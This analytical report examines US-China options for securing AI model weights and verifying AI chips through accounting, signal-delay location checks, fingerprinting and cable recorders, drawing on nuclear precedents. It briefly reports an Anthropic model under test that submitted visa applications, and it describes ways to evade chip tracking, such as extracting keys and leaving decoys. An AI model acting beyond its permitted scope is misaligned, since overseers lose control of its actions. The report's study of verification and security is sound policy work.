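A strict limit on outgoing data can make stealing a model's weights take longer than waiting for an open-weight equivalent. According to Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after the first closed model with the same score. If that closed model were a one-terabyte file, a thief who began copying it at 1 megabit a second on the day of its release would have needed 93 days, finishing about a month after anyone could download a model of similar general ability.

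A thief gains more by stealing a model earlier. If a company finishes a model two months before releasing it, and an equally good open-weight model appears three months after the release, someone who steals the model on completion has a five-month lead over everyone who waits for the open-weight model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the published lags may understate the lead that the best security protects. Distillation may also be keeping the lags short. Moonshot and Z.AI, which made the leading open-weight models in these comparisons, are both on the American agencies' list. If American companies managed to stop distillation, the lags might grow, and the weights would be worth guarding for longer.

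Plutonium ages far more slowly than model weights. Plutonium-239, the isotope that matters most for weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium lasts far longer. The uranium at Ulba was still weapons-grade long after the submarine project that had needed it. Model weights locked away in 1995 would by now be only of historical interest, but a fence built around plutonium or uranium that year still protects something dangerous in 2026, if anyone has maintained it.

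A stolen model keeps its abilities even as the advantage of having it fades. If it can help someone engineer a pathogen now, it will still be able to in ten years. Theft stops mattering only once a model with the same ability is free to download, and by then the danger has spread to everyone. AISI therefore describes the lag before such a release as time for defenders to prepare. A few months can help a software company a great deal in repairing flaws, provided that it has early access to the strongest models and uses the time. They help much less against a pathogen, since developing and distributing a vaccine may take longer.

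Open release also limits what two governments could achieve by securing weights together. If Washington and Beijing protected every private model perfectly but their companies kept publishing models of similar ability a few months later, the security would delay criminals by only those few months. An agreement to withhold models with particular hazardous capabilities would do more against third parties than any amount of security, but neither government seems close to one. Mozilla reports that Washington considered banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

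### The case for more prevention

The risk of copying can also be a reason to spend more on security. Arnold objects that American policy relies on catching spies after they have got in, as in the indictment of a Chinese national for allegedly stealing AI technology from Google. An arrest doesn't recover the technology, whereas border guards, police and informants may find stolen uranium before anyone builds a bomb.

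Suppose that stolen uranium and stolen model weights would each cause $50 billion in damage if used, and that police recover stolen uranium before it is used in half of all cases. Preventing a theft of uranium is then worth $25 billion on average. The chance of recovering every copy of stolen weights is close to zero, so preventing their theft is worth nearly $50 billion. Governments should therefore be willing to pay almost twice as much to prevent the theft of weights.

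The argument is sound, but the two thefts would rarely do equal harm. A model only slightly better than what anyone can download would cause little extra damage if stolen, so even perfect prevention would be worth little. The argument applies best to a model with a dangerous ability that no open-weight model has yet, especially before its release. Because such models are few, a company can afford to keep one or two of them in an enclave and leave its other models under ordinary protection. Detecting thefts remains useful because, although a company can't undo a theft, it can warn the people whose systems the stolen model might be used to attack.

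### Which kinds of security help would carry over

Much of the general knowledge is already public. Any Chinese company can read RAND's five security levels and the level 5 draft, a set of additions to a widely used American catalogue of security measures. In July, the American standards agency NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft on threats to AI data centers. At a NIST (2026) workshop that month, speakers also presented a RAND standard for level 3 and a government framework for data center security. This kind of help resembles the early permissive action links, because the recipient can take the idea and build its own version without letting outsiders in.

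Hardware designs carry over in the same way and may already be moving in both directions. Thiergart and colleagues cite two promising approaches to designing a chip that keeps weights safe even if an intruder controls the rest of the machine. One is a research project called Ascend-CC. Ascend is the AI chip line of the Chinese company Huawei. Engineers in either country can copy and check a published design, but finished equipment is harder to share safely because it could contain a hidden weakness.

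Advice about a particular site is more useful than general advice, but much riskier. An adviser has to see how the site works to identify which door, account or supplier is the weak point, and the host then has to trust the adviser's government not to use what it has learned. The adviser also reveals information, since engineers are likely to look first for faults they have seen at home. RAND's measures for level 4 include keeping the details of the security system secret, so a company trying to meet that standard would violate it by inviting a rival's experts to inspect its defences.

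American and Chinese engineers could discuss level 3 of RAND's scale in general terms, including how to limit staff access and track copies, and leave each country to build levels 4 and 5 alone. Level 3 is meant to stop criminals, terrorists and disgruntled employees, whom both governments have reason to fear, while levels 4 and 5 are meant largely to stop each other's intelligence services. This limit on cooperation will probably shift as criminals get better hacking tools, because stopping them will require more of the measures that each government would prefer its rival not to have.

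## Tests and designs for counting and checking AI chips

Thieves can copy model weights but not AI chips, so inspectors could treat chips much as American specialists treated Russian plutonium, by listing them, labeling them and returning later to count them.

### A material balance for a data center

Nuclear accountants start with the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with a count. The table applies their method to a hypothetical data center over one year. It uses a scrapping rate of 0.45 per cent a year, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) takes from a study of 1,056 chips at an American supercomputing center.

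| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20,000 |
| Plus receipts | 5,000 |
| Minus shipments | 1,000 |
| Minus scrapped chips | 90 |
| Expected stock | 23,910 |
| Count | 23,400 |
| Gap | 510 |

Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in one respect, because they are whole objects with serial numbers. An honest count should match the records exactly, and an inspector can identify any missing chips. Plutonium moves through a plant as liquid and powder, and a 1 per cent error in measuring 800 kilograms could hide the loss of enough for a bomb.

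The gap would not show where the chips went, or whether someone stole them, sold them or entered the same delivery twice. A perfect match would not prove much either, because managers could have recorded working chips as scrapped, left a delivery out of the books or filled empty racks with fakes. Inspectors can make false scrapping harder by asking to see the broken chips and questioning any site whose scrap rate is far above 0.45 per cent.

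In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, as Avellar and Grunewald recount it, the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen describes smugglers who learned of an upcoming inspection and copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines. Fake plutonium would fail a radiation test. The nearest equivalent test for a chip is to switch it on and have it sign a message with a secret key stored inside it, a process called attestation.

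Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors since 2023, while Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI does not treat the missing 50,000 as proof of smuggling, and its calculations allow for the possibility that none reached China. Some could be in a warehouse or at a site Nvidia did not visit.

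Because counting every chip is slow, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the American export control agency pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. In the invented data center, a request for 100 chips would have about an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of the 510 missing chips (1 − (1 − 510/23,910)^100). If only 16 were missing, the chance would be about 6 per cent. No export control agency uses this method yet.

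### Where chips differ from fissile material

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips can be enough to run a stolen AI model. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 can hold a one-terabyte file of weights. Together they cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips. Chip accounting is therefore much better at exposing a government's large training project than at stopping criminals from using stolen weights. Nunn-Lugar's work on nuclear material, by contrast, addressed the danger of theft by third parties.

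Criminals may not need to own any chips, because they can rent them. A material balance would show every rented chip in its proper place, so auditors would also need the cloud company's customer records. In April 2026, according to Epoch AI, American rules still generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips outside China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Commerce Department tightened its controls on overseas access to advanced computing.

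Chips also have many civilian uses, whereas few people outside governments ever had a lawful reason to own weapons-grade uranium. Most of the world's advanced chips do ordinary commercial work, so an inspector can't treat an unfamiliar stock of them as suspicious in itself. There are also far more chips to count than there were buildings to protect. The Americans had 252 Russian buildings to protect, while Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

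Those 800,000 chips had the computing power of 2 million H100s, so an inventory has to weight each chip by its computing power. Inspectors have to keep revising the weights, because the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Rapid improvement also helps inspectors a little, because a hidden stock of chips matters less each year, unlike hidden plutonium.

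### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimating how many chips are smuggled into a country means drawing up a material balance for the whole country without access to its records. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gives a middle estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Grunewald and Fist ran many simulations of two smuggling routes, varying their guesses about each unknown. In one route, shell companies bought small batches from resellers in third countries. In the other, smugglers set up cloud companies as fronts, bought large batches directly from manufacturers and sent some of the chips on to China.

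Epoch AI combines two methods to estimate how many AI chips were smuggled into China through the end of 2025. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. Epoch AI discounts the doubtful cases, then scales up the total on the assumption that between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling becomes public. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by the amount each sells. The middle estimates are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents respectively. The combined estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

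Epoch AI's middle estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, fairly close to the CNAS figure. This agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI took part of its second method from the CNAS model. A third estimate, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, starts from the CNAS figure. Customs records are more independent. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the difference, but so might differences in how the two countries classify the same goods.

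The highest figure in Epoch AI's range is more than five times the lowest. Governments could not build a reliable opening inventory on an estimate this uncertain, so any agreement to limit computing power would have to begin with a search for undeclared chips.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

A server at a known location can check whether a chip is within a certain distance. It sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, because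 network congestion can also delay replies from nearby chips.

Engineers have made a rudimentary version work on H100s, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing the feature, which will reportedly appear first on its newer Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

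The method works only while the chip is connected to a network, so it can't track a chip in a crate. It also depends on the chip's key staying secret. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that Nvidia did not design its key storage to withstand experts with physical access, who might extract the key with ion beams or laser microscopes. Those experts could then move the chip and leave a decoy to answer in its place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers tracking by signal delay highly feasible within two to four years. It also judges that the H100's safeguard against reinstalling older software is probably not secure enough, so new chips might be necessary.

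Tee and Happel tested a way to identify chips without a key. Their program makes the many processors inside a chip race each other. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which they finish, which the program records as a fingerprint. A server changes the conditions of the race each time, so an owner can't replay an old answer. On 24 rented Nvidia H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and every time when it used the better match of two runs. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay stable after a chip is moved or across a range of temperatures, or that the method can tell apart many more chips.

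The fingerprint also takes about 2.9 seconds to compute, far longer than the signal takes to travel. Tee and Happel acknowledge that an owner might speed up the program to hide a longer signal journey. By their figures, running it 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of more than 4,000 kilometres. The fingerprint could help identify which chip is responding, but so far it is a poor basis for measuring distance.

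A government might also object to a rival knowing where its chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a method, still at the design stage, in which the chip's own secure processor would time the signals without identifying itself to the server. The processor would then sign a statement that the chip is in a permitted area and reveal nothing more about its location.

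### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The department could choose location checks by signal delay, on-site audits or statements from the companies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the committee's text provides only for "periodic" audits, which would give smugglers time to prepare. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the accounts of copied serial numbers support the point.

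The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026. In November it was one of three chip bills that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved attaching three export-control bills to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this was the last approval they needed. Congress had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear what form of tracking, if any, would survive.

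Avellar and Grunewald hope that methods built for export controls could later help monitor international agreements on AI. The engineering may carry over, but the politics are harder, because China has little reason to trust a tracking system that the United States first set up to keep chips away from it. In July, Beijing denounced the proposed measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the bills would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

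### Checking what a chip has run

A chip's location does not show whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Nvidia already sells chips with confidential computing that can sign a record of the software that started on them. Like the location check, these records are vulnerable to physical attack because they rely on the same stored keys.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, describes several ways to learn more. Inspectors could meter a data center's power use and infer from it what kind of work the center is doing. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential files, report only whether the owner had broken an agreement, and then have its memory of the files erased. Inspectors could also repeat a small sample of the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes recording such samples with devices that are attached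 to the cables between servers and that both sides have examined beforehand.

A recording device on the cable could pick a random piece of traffic and store a short code calculated from it. The owner would later load the model and the original inputs into a sealed computer, which would repeat the work, calculate a code from the result and compare it with the stored one. The computer would display "match" or "no match" and erase everything else, much as the nuclear information barrier hides a warhead's measurements. If 1 per cent of the work were secret training that the owner had disguised as something else, 300 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one piece.

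IFP writes that most of the promising methods do not yet have working prototypes, and that barely 50 people in the world work on the problem, even by some optimistic counts. The checks would also cover only the buildings that a government declares. Inspectors who concentrated on Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s missed its secret weapons program.

### A ban on large training runs, and a data center to test the checks

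The most demanding plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It proposes a US-China agreement that would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 calculations, would have been illegal. Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, power use, informants and surprise inspections, and would track new chips as manufacturers produced them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, but on-chip mechanisms would later allow fewer inspections.

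The cap leaves two gaps. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10^15 calculations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the upper limit but only a week to reach the lower one, so a small group could do training that officially needs approval without being monitored. The same 16 chips could also run a stolen one-terabyte model. Both gaps would matter to a plan for keeping dangerous models from criminals, though they matter little to one for preventing superintelligence. MIRI's researchers accept that verification could leak sensitive information, that the United States would give up its lead, and that the political will does not yet exist.

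IFP plans to develop the tools before anyone has agreed on the rules. The plan followed a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. IFP proposes a consortium of companies, philanthropists and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The consortium would provide clusters of chips for engineers to test, tamper with and break. A single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions.

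The consortium would also run a contest in which teams make mock agreements about how to use their clusters, then win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that others cheated. This would be a tougher test than the Los Alamos demonstration of the information barrier, because everyone there wanted the device to work. A pilot data center would then combine the best methods and run leading AI models, so engineers could learn what the checks cost and intelligence agencies could look for ways around them.

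IFP's precedent is Project Vela, an American research program on checking Soviet compliance with the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests. Vela suits the plan better than Nunn-Lugar does, because one country can develop verification tools before a rival agrees to use them. IFP's consortium would be an American project, though IFP also suggests that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

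### Building equipment that a rival would trust

The two governments could pay jointly for test clusters, timing servers, seals, meters, cable recorders and perhaps a pilot data center. Each could afford all of these alone, but a shared budget would give engineers from both countries a right to examine the designs and try to defeat them, which is a different purpose from Nunn-Lugar's. A pilot could avoid some conflicts with export controls by using older chips that Washington still allows China to buy, such as the H200.

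Timing servers would be the easiest part to share. Each country could run its own and accept a chip's location only if those servers confirmed it. A device inside a rival's data center is harder to trust, because it raises the same fears of hidden transmitters and rigged displays as the information barrier does.

One solution is to choose at random which devices to install. Suppose one country makes 50 cable recorders and hides a transmitter in five of them. If the other country picks 10 at random and takes them apart, there is a 69 per cent chance that they include at least one of the five. If it picks 20, the chance rises to 93 per cent. The two countries could also put separate recorders on the same cable, each built from its own components, and investigate whenever the results differ. Russian engineers had similar reasons for using their own components in the warhead-monitoring system.

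Taking devices apart works only if inspectors can recognise a fault. A recorder can be simple, with old, well-understood parts and software that never changes. An advanced AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, and its maker regularly updates its software, so even experts examining a sample could miss a hidden weakness. Rivals would therefore do better to build the recorders together and let each country choose its own AI chips.

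## How private ownership changes who can consent, pay and grant access

Engineers would need the owner's permission to attach a jointly built recorder to a cable in a data center. In the 1990s, a state owned the sites that Cooperative Threat Reduction secured, so a president or a ministry could grant access. Today companies own the leading AI models, and the chips that run a model often belong to a different company from the one that trained it. A government that wants to accept a rival's help, or to offer its own, needs those companies to agree.

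### An American company

If the US and Chinese governments agreed to let specialists from both countries inspect and improve the protection of an American company's model weights, the company's executives would also have to consent, probably with the approval of a board that answers to shareholders. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider would have to consent too.

The president could try to overrule the companies using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilising industry. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) write in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that the act lets a president claim chips and energy for defence work and demand information from companies. They also read it as letting the president make companies join a security partnership. But Congress has to renew most of these powers every few years, and the renewal in force when they wrote ran only until September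 2025. A president who used the act to bring Chinese engineers into an American data center would also have to persuade a court that this served national defence. The company might also claim compensation, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1984, in a case about the chemical company Monsanto, that trade secrets can be property that the government may not take without paying.

Even a willing company would need government approval to admit the foreign specialists, because American export law counts showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export. The government and the owner could each veto access, whereas in Russia one ministry held both vetoes.

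Paying for security would be easier than it was under Cooperative Threat Reduction, because a leading AI company can raise far more money than a security program would cost. The company may still spend too little, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people, and its own government could reasonably make up the difference. Chinese funding would add little and would raise suspicion.

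Liability is harder, because Moscow could accept it for the whole country in 1992, but a government can't accept a loss on behalf of a company's shareholders. Suppose better security is worth $30 million a year to the company and the two governments offer another $40 million. If the visits add a 1 per cent yearly chance of a leak that would cost the company $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, and the company should refuse. The governments could promise to cover the loss, but they would then have to agree on whether the visitors had caused it, and a copied file seldom contains evidence of who copied it. Congress limited the liability of nuclear plant operators in 1957, but that law protects operators against claims from other people, whereas the company itself might suffer the largest loss from a leak of weights.

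The company's own engineers would maintain the upgrade. They have skills that the staff at many Russian sites lacked, but they would have less reason to keep guarding a model once a newer one had replaced it, even if the old one could still help someone make a pathogen. A company can also go bankrupt, and a buyer might not want to keep paying for the guards.

### A Chinese company

Most leading Chinese developers are private companies too, but their government has much more power over them. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. The Data Security Law of 2021 lets the authorities review any data handling that might affect national security. Rules from 2023 require many companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering generative AI to the public. A founder could hardly refuse an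 inspection that Beijing wanted, and would take a serious personal risk by accepting American help that Beijing had not approved.

In China, a few officials could decide on consent and access, much as officials did in Russia. The Chinese officials could also subsidise the work and order the company to maintain it. A company that lost its weights after an officially approved visit would be unlikely to recover the loss from the state.

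The same powers reduce what an American donor would gain. Better security at a Chinese company would help protect its weights from criminals, terrorists and foreign spies, including American ones, but not from the Chinese government, which can simply ask the company for them.

Since 2021, China has required the maker of a network product to report any software flaw in it to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rules also forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreigners other than the product's maker. An American specialist who found a weakness in a Chinese data center might therefore break the law by telling colleagues at home. If American companies used the flawed product, the Chinese government could learn how to break into their systems before those companies knew about the flaw.

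### American law on helping a Chinese developer

The main obstacle on the American side is the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces. They cover technology as well as goods, and technology includes the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. An engineer can export that information by sending an email, talking on the phone or letting a visitor look at a machine. Even a conversation in California can count as an export to China if the other person is a Chinese citizen without permanent residence in the United States.

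Under US export regulations, an American needs a licence to explain to a Chinese company how to design or make an advanced AI chip, including one that keeps model weights encrypted. General advice about guards and passwords usually needs no licence, and published information is exempt. But supplying even ordinary American technology to a company on the Entity List generally requires a licence. The list names foreign organisations that the US government considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. The Commerce Department added Huawei in 2019 and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, in January 2025.

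Export rules can also improve security. In January 2025 Commerce issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models and made companies secure models they kept abroad. In May 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* urges the government to work with industry on similar security requirements. Commerce tightened overseas access to advanced computing in November 2026, which does not suggest that it is eager to license help for Chinese developers.

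If officials decided that security help was a defence service, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations would apply, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licences for China. Zelikow and colleagues expect these regulations to obstruct AI security work even among allies.

Trade secret law also makes it harder for companies to share their security methods. Under federal law, information is a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. A company that explained its defences to a competitor without a strict confidentiality agreement could lose trade secret protection for them, and some of the secrets might belong to its chipmaker or cloud provider. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority, so an agency that had learned from Google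 how to protect weights could not pass the method on to DeepSeek unless the law or Google allowed it.

Congress could remove most of these barriers, since it wrote the laws behind them and gave the Nunn-Lugar program its legal authority in 1991. But it has tended to restrict cooperation with rival states. Since 2011 it has barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China without special clearance.

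### What governments already ask of companies

The US government now requires less of AI companies on security than it did in 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes rules that required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights from theft. President Biden set those rules in an executive order that President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

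The federal measures that followed are voluntary. The consultancy EY reports that several developers agreed in May 2026 to give the Commerce Department's AI center access to models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes a 2 June order that set up a voluntary review of this kind. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the order also told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to work with industry to find and fix software flaws.

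On 29 September Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of oversight: internal controls on models, a team to check the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for the controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their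 work.

Trump called the tech firms' accord on policing their own AI development "morally binding", and its text acknowledges that Congress might later turn the steps into law (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The accord's security provisions mostly concern harm a model might do to others. Under the accord, companies should monitor whether a model creates cyber, biological or chemical risks and prevent it from breaking into other systems. None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, sets a standard for protecting the weights from theft or gives government inspectors the right to enter a site. Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers run other developers' models, are not among the six companies.

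*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House task force in charge of AI has since told companies to report incidents. The task force's first action followed a case in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This case too involved a model's behaviour rather than a theft.

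Other governments do have laws that address theft. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights. The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Neither law specifies which class of attacker a company must be able to stop.

The accord's auditors could still be useful to a foreign donor. The Energy Department was willing to accept directors' signatures as evidence from Russian sites, and an outside auditor's certificate would be better evidence. A company that already admitted auditors would reveal little more by letting one confirm a single agreed fact to a foreign government. But the donor would have to trust an auditor whom the company pays.

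### Hospitals that own dangerous material

A government can pay for security at privately owned sites. American hospitals and laboratories own machines that irradiate blood with caesium-137, which a thief could use in a dirty bomb. Regulators set minimum security rules for these machines. The Energy Department offers to pay for security beyond that minimum, but owners can refuse.

GAO reported in 2012 that the department had spent $105 million by March of that year on security upgrades at 321 of the 1,503 medical facilities it had identified as having high-risk sources, or about $327,000 per upgraded facility. The money bought cameras, stronger doors, iris scanners and tamper alarms. The department covered upkeep for the first few years, and then the owner had to pay. Fourteen facilities had turned the offer down, including four in large urban areas. One hospital refused partly because of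 the cost, although the local police considered it high-risk.

The department also helps owners get rid of their caesium. A 2018 law lets it pay up to half the price of a replacement that uses no radioactive material, usually an X-ray machine, and the department removes the old source. The law set a goal of replacing every caesium blood irradiator in the country by the end of 2027 but left participation voluntary. Removal carries its own risks. In May 2019 a contractor removing a source from a research building at a Seattle hospital accidentally breached its capsule and contaminated 13 people.

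The hospital program is good evidence that governments can protect assets they don't own, and an American program for AI companies could work in much the same way. The federal government could pay for hardware limits on outgoing data, companies could agree to maintain them, and regulators could set minimum requirements for companies that refused.

Securing radioactive sources in hospitals is a much weaker precedent for help between rivals. An AI company's weights are its main commercial asset, and a specialist who learns how to protect them may also learn how to steal them. A hospital does not depend on caesium for its income and can use an X-ray machine to treat blood instead. A technician who installs an alarm there learns nothing that would help another hospital take its patients. The United States did help secure radioactive sources in China before the 2008 Olympics, but those sources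 had no comparable commercial value.

The nearest AI equivalent of an unwanted caesium source is a discontinued model that still has hazardous capabilities. The company that owns it would lose little if a government paid to store the weights offline or to confirm that every copy had been deleted.

### Government custody or closer partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies join companies in a project to train the most advanced models at heavily secured sites. He argues that this would be more secure and more legitimate than projects run by large technology companies or a single state. Governments could bring companies in by making access to advanced chips conditional on taking part. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, while sensitive export-controlled nuclear goods have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. Belfield accepts that the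 case would be weaker if large data centers became less important, either because algorithms improved or because training could be spread across many sites.

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece argues that companies can't stop a foreign state's hackers without the government's intelligence and legal powers, and that officials know too little about unreleased models. It recommends measures short of shared ownership: classified threat briefings, voluntary security guidelines, and a lead agency that would offer AI developers tailored help, as the Energy Department does for electricity companies.

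Zelikow and colleagues also want a partnership, and they warn against relying too much on nationalisation or "blunt coercion". Their strongest reason is that private investors pay for most AI development, and government revenue probably could not replace their money. Belfield expected that a leading training run in 2030 might require hundreds of billions of dollars, many times the cost of the whole American program to secure Russian nuclear material. Talent is another concern, because the best researchers come from many countries and can choose their employer. Enough of them would have to believe that the work made more than one country safer.

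A government is not necessarily a safer custodian than a company. The Cipher Brief notes that Chinese hackers have broken into both the State Department and Microsoft. Government ownership would not fix the flaws in commercial chips, though it might make it easier to vet staff and accept the inconvenience of a level 5 site.

Government custody would again let a few officials sign for the assets, as they did in Kazakhstan, but it would probably make cooperation with a rival harder overall. The officials would probably classify the weights and the details of their protection, and Beijing could reasonably take a government-run AI project for a weapons program. They could also refuse access, as Russia's atomic energy ministry often did. A partnership that leaves the weights with the company, while the government supplies intelligence, vetting and some of the money, would achieve much of the security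 at far lower cost. It would also leave room for an outside auditor whom a foreign government might believe.

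## What the United States and China have agreed and what analysts propose

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had publicly offered the other money or equipment to protect AI assets, or let the other's specialists into a site.

### Official talks from 2024 to May 2026

The two governments held their first dedicated talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. MacCarthy and Schonander call the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement concerned how each state would run its own forces, so it did not require either to disclose anything to the other.

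Talks resumed under President Trump at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. This is the closest either government has come to publicly voicing the fear behind the Nunn-Lugar program, that someone outside both governments would get hold of something dangerous. "Exploiting" a model could mean stealing its weights or misusing a customer account, and a protocol would need different measures for each. China's foreign ministry was less specific, describing constructive exchanges and an agreement to hold talks between the governments, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), from Xinhua, the state news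 agency. Neither government seems to have published a protocol since.

Trade negotiators now run most of this work. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, citing Reuters, see this as practical because the trade teams already meet often and have a fairly stable channel. The arrangement avoids the Geneva mismatch, but trade negotiators are not security engineers. They are also used to bargaining and may hold back a useful security measure to win a concession on tariffs.

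### The September agreement

On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country tell the other about any AI incident serious enough to be a national security event. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that these controls are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. Nikkei had reported that the Americans also planned to ask AI laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. That would have involved the companies that hold the model weights, but neither government's account of the later agreement includes such sharing.

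Xi arrived in Washington on a state visit that week, and he and Trump agreed to the alert channel. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents" and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. China's State Council announced the same channel and dialogue but used "AI" instead of "SI". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term. Beijing said it "respects" the change, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026), but continued to use "AI".

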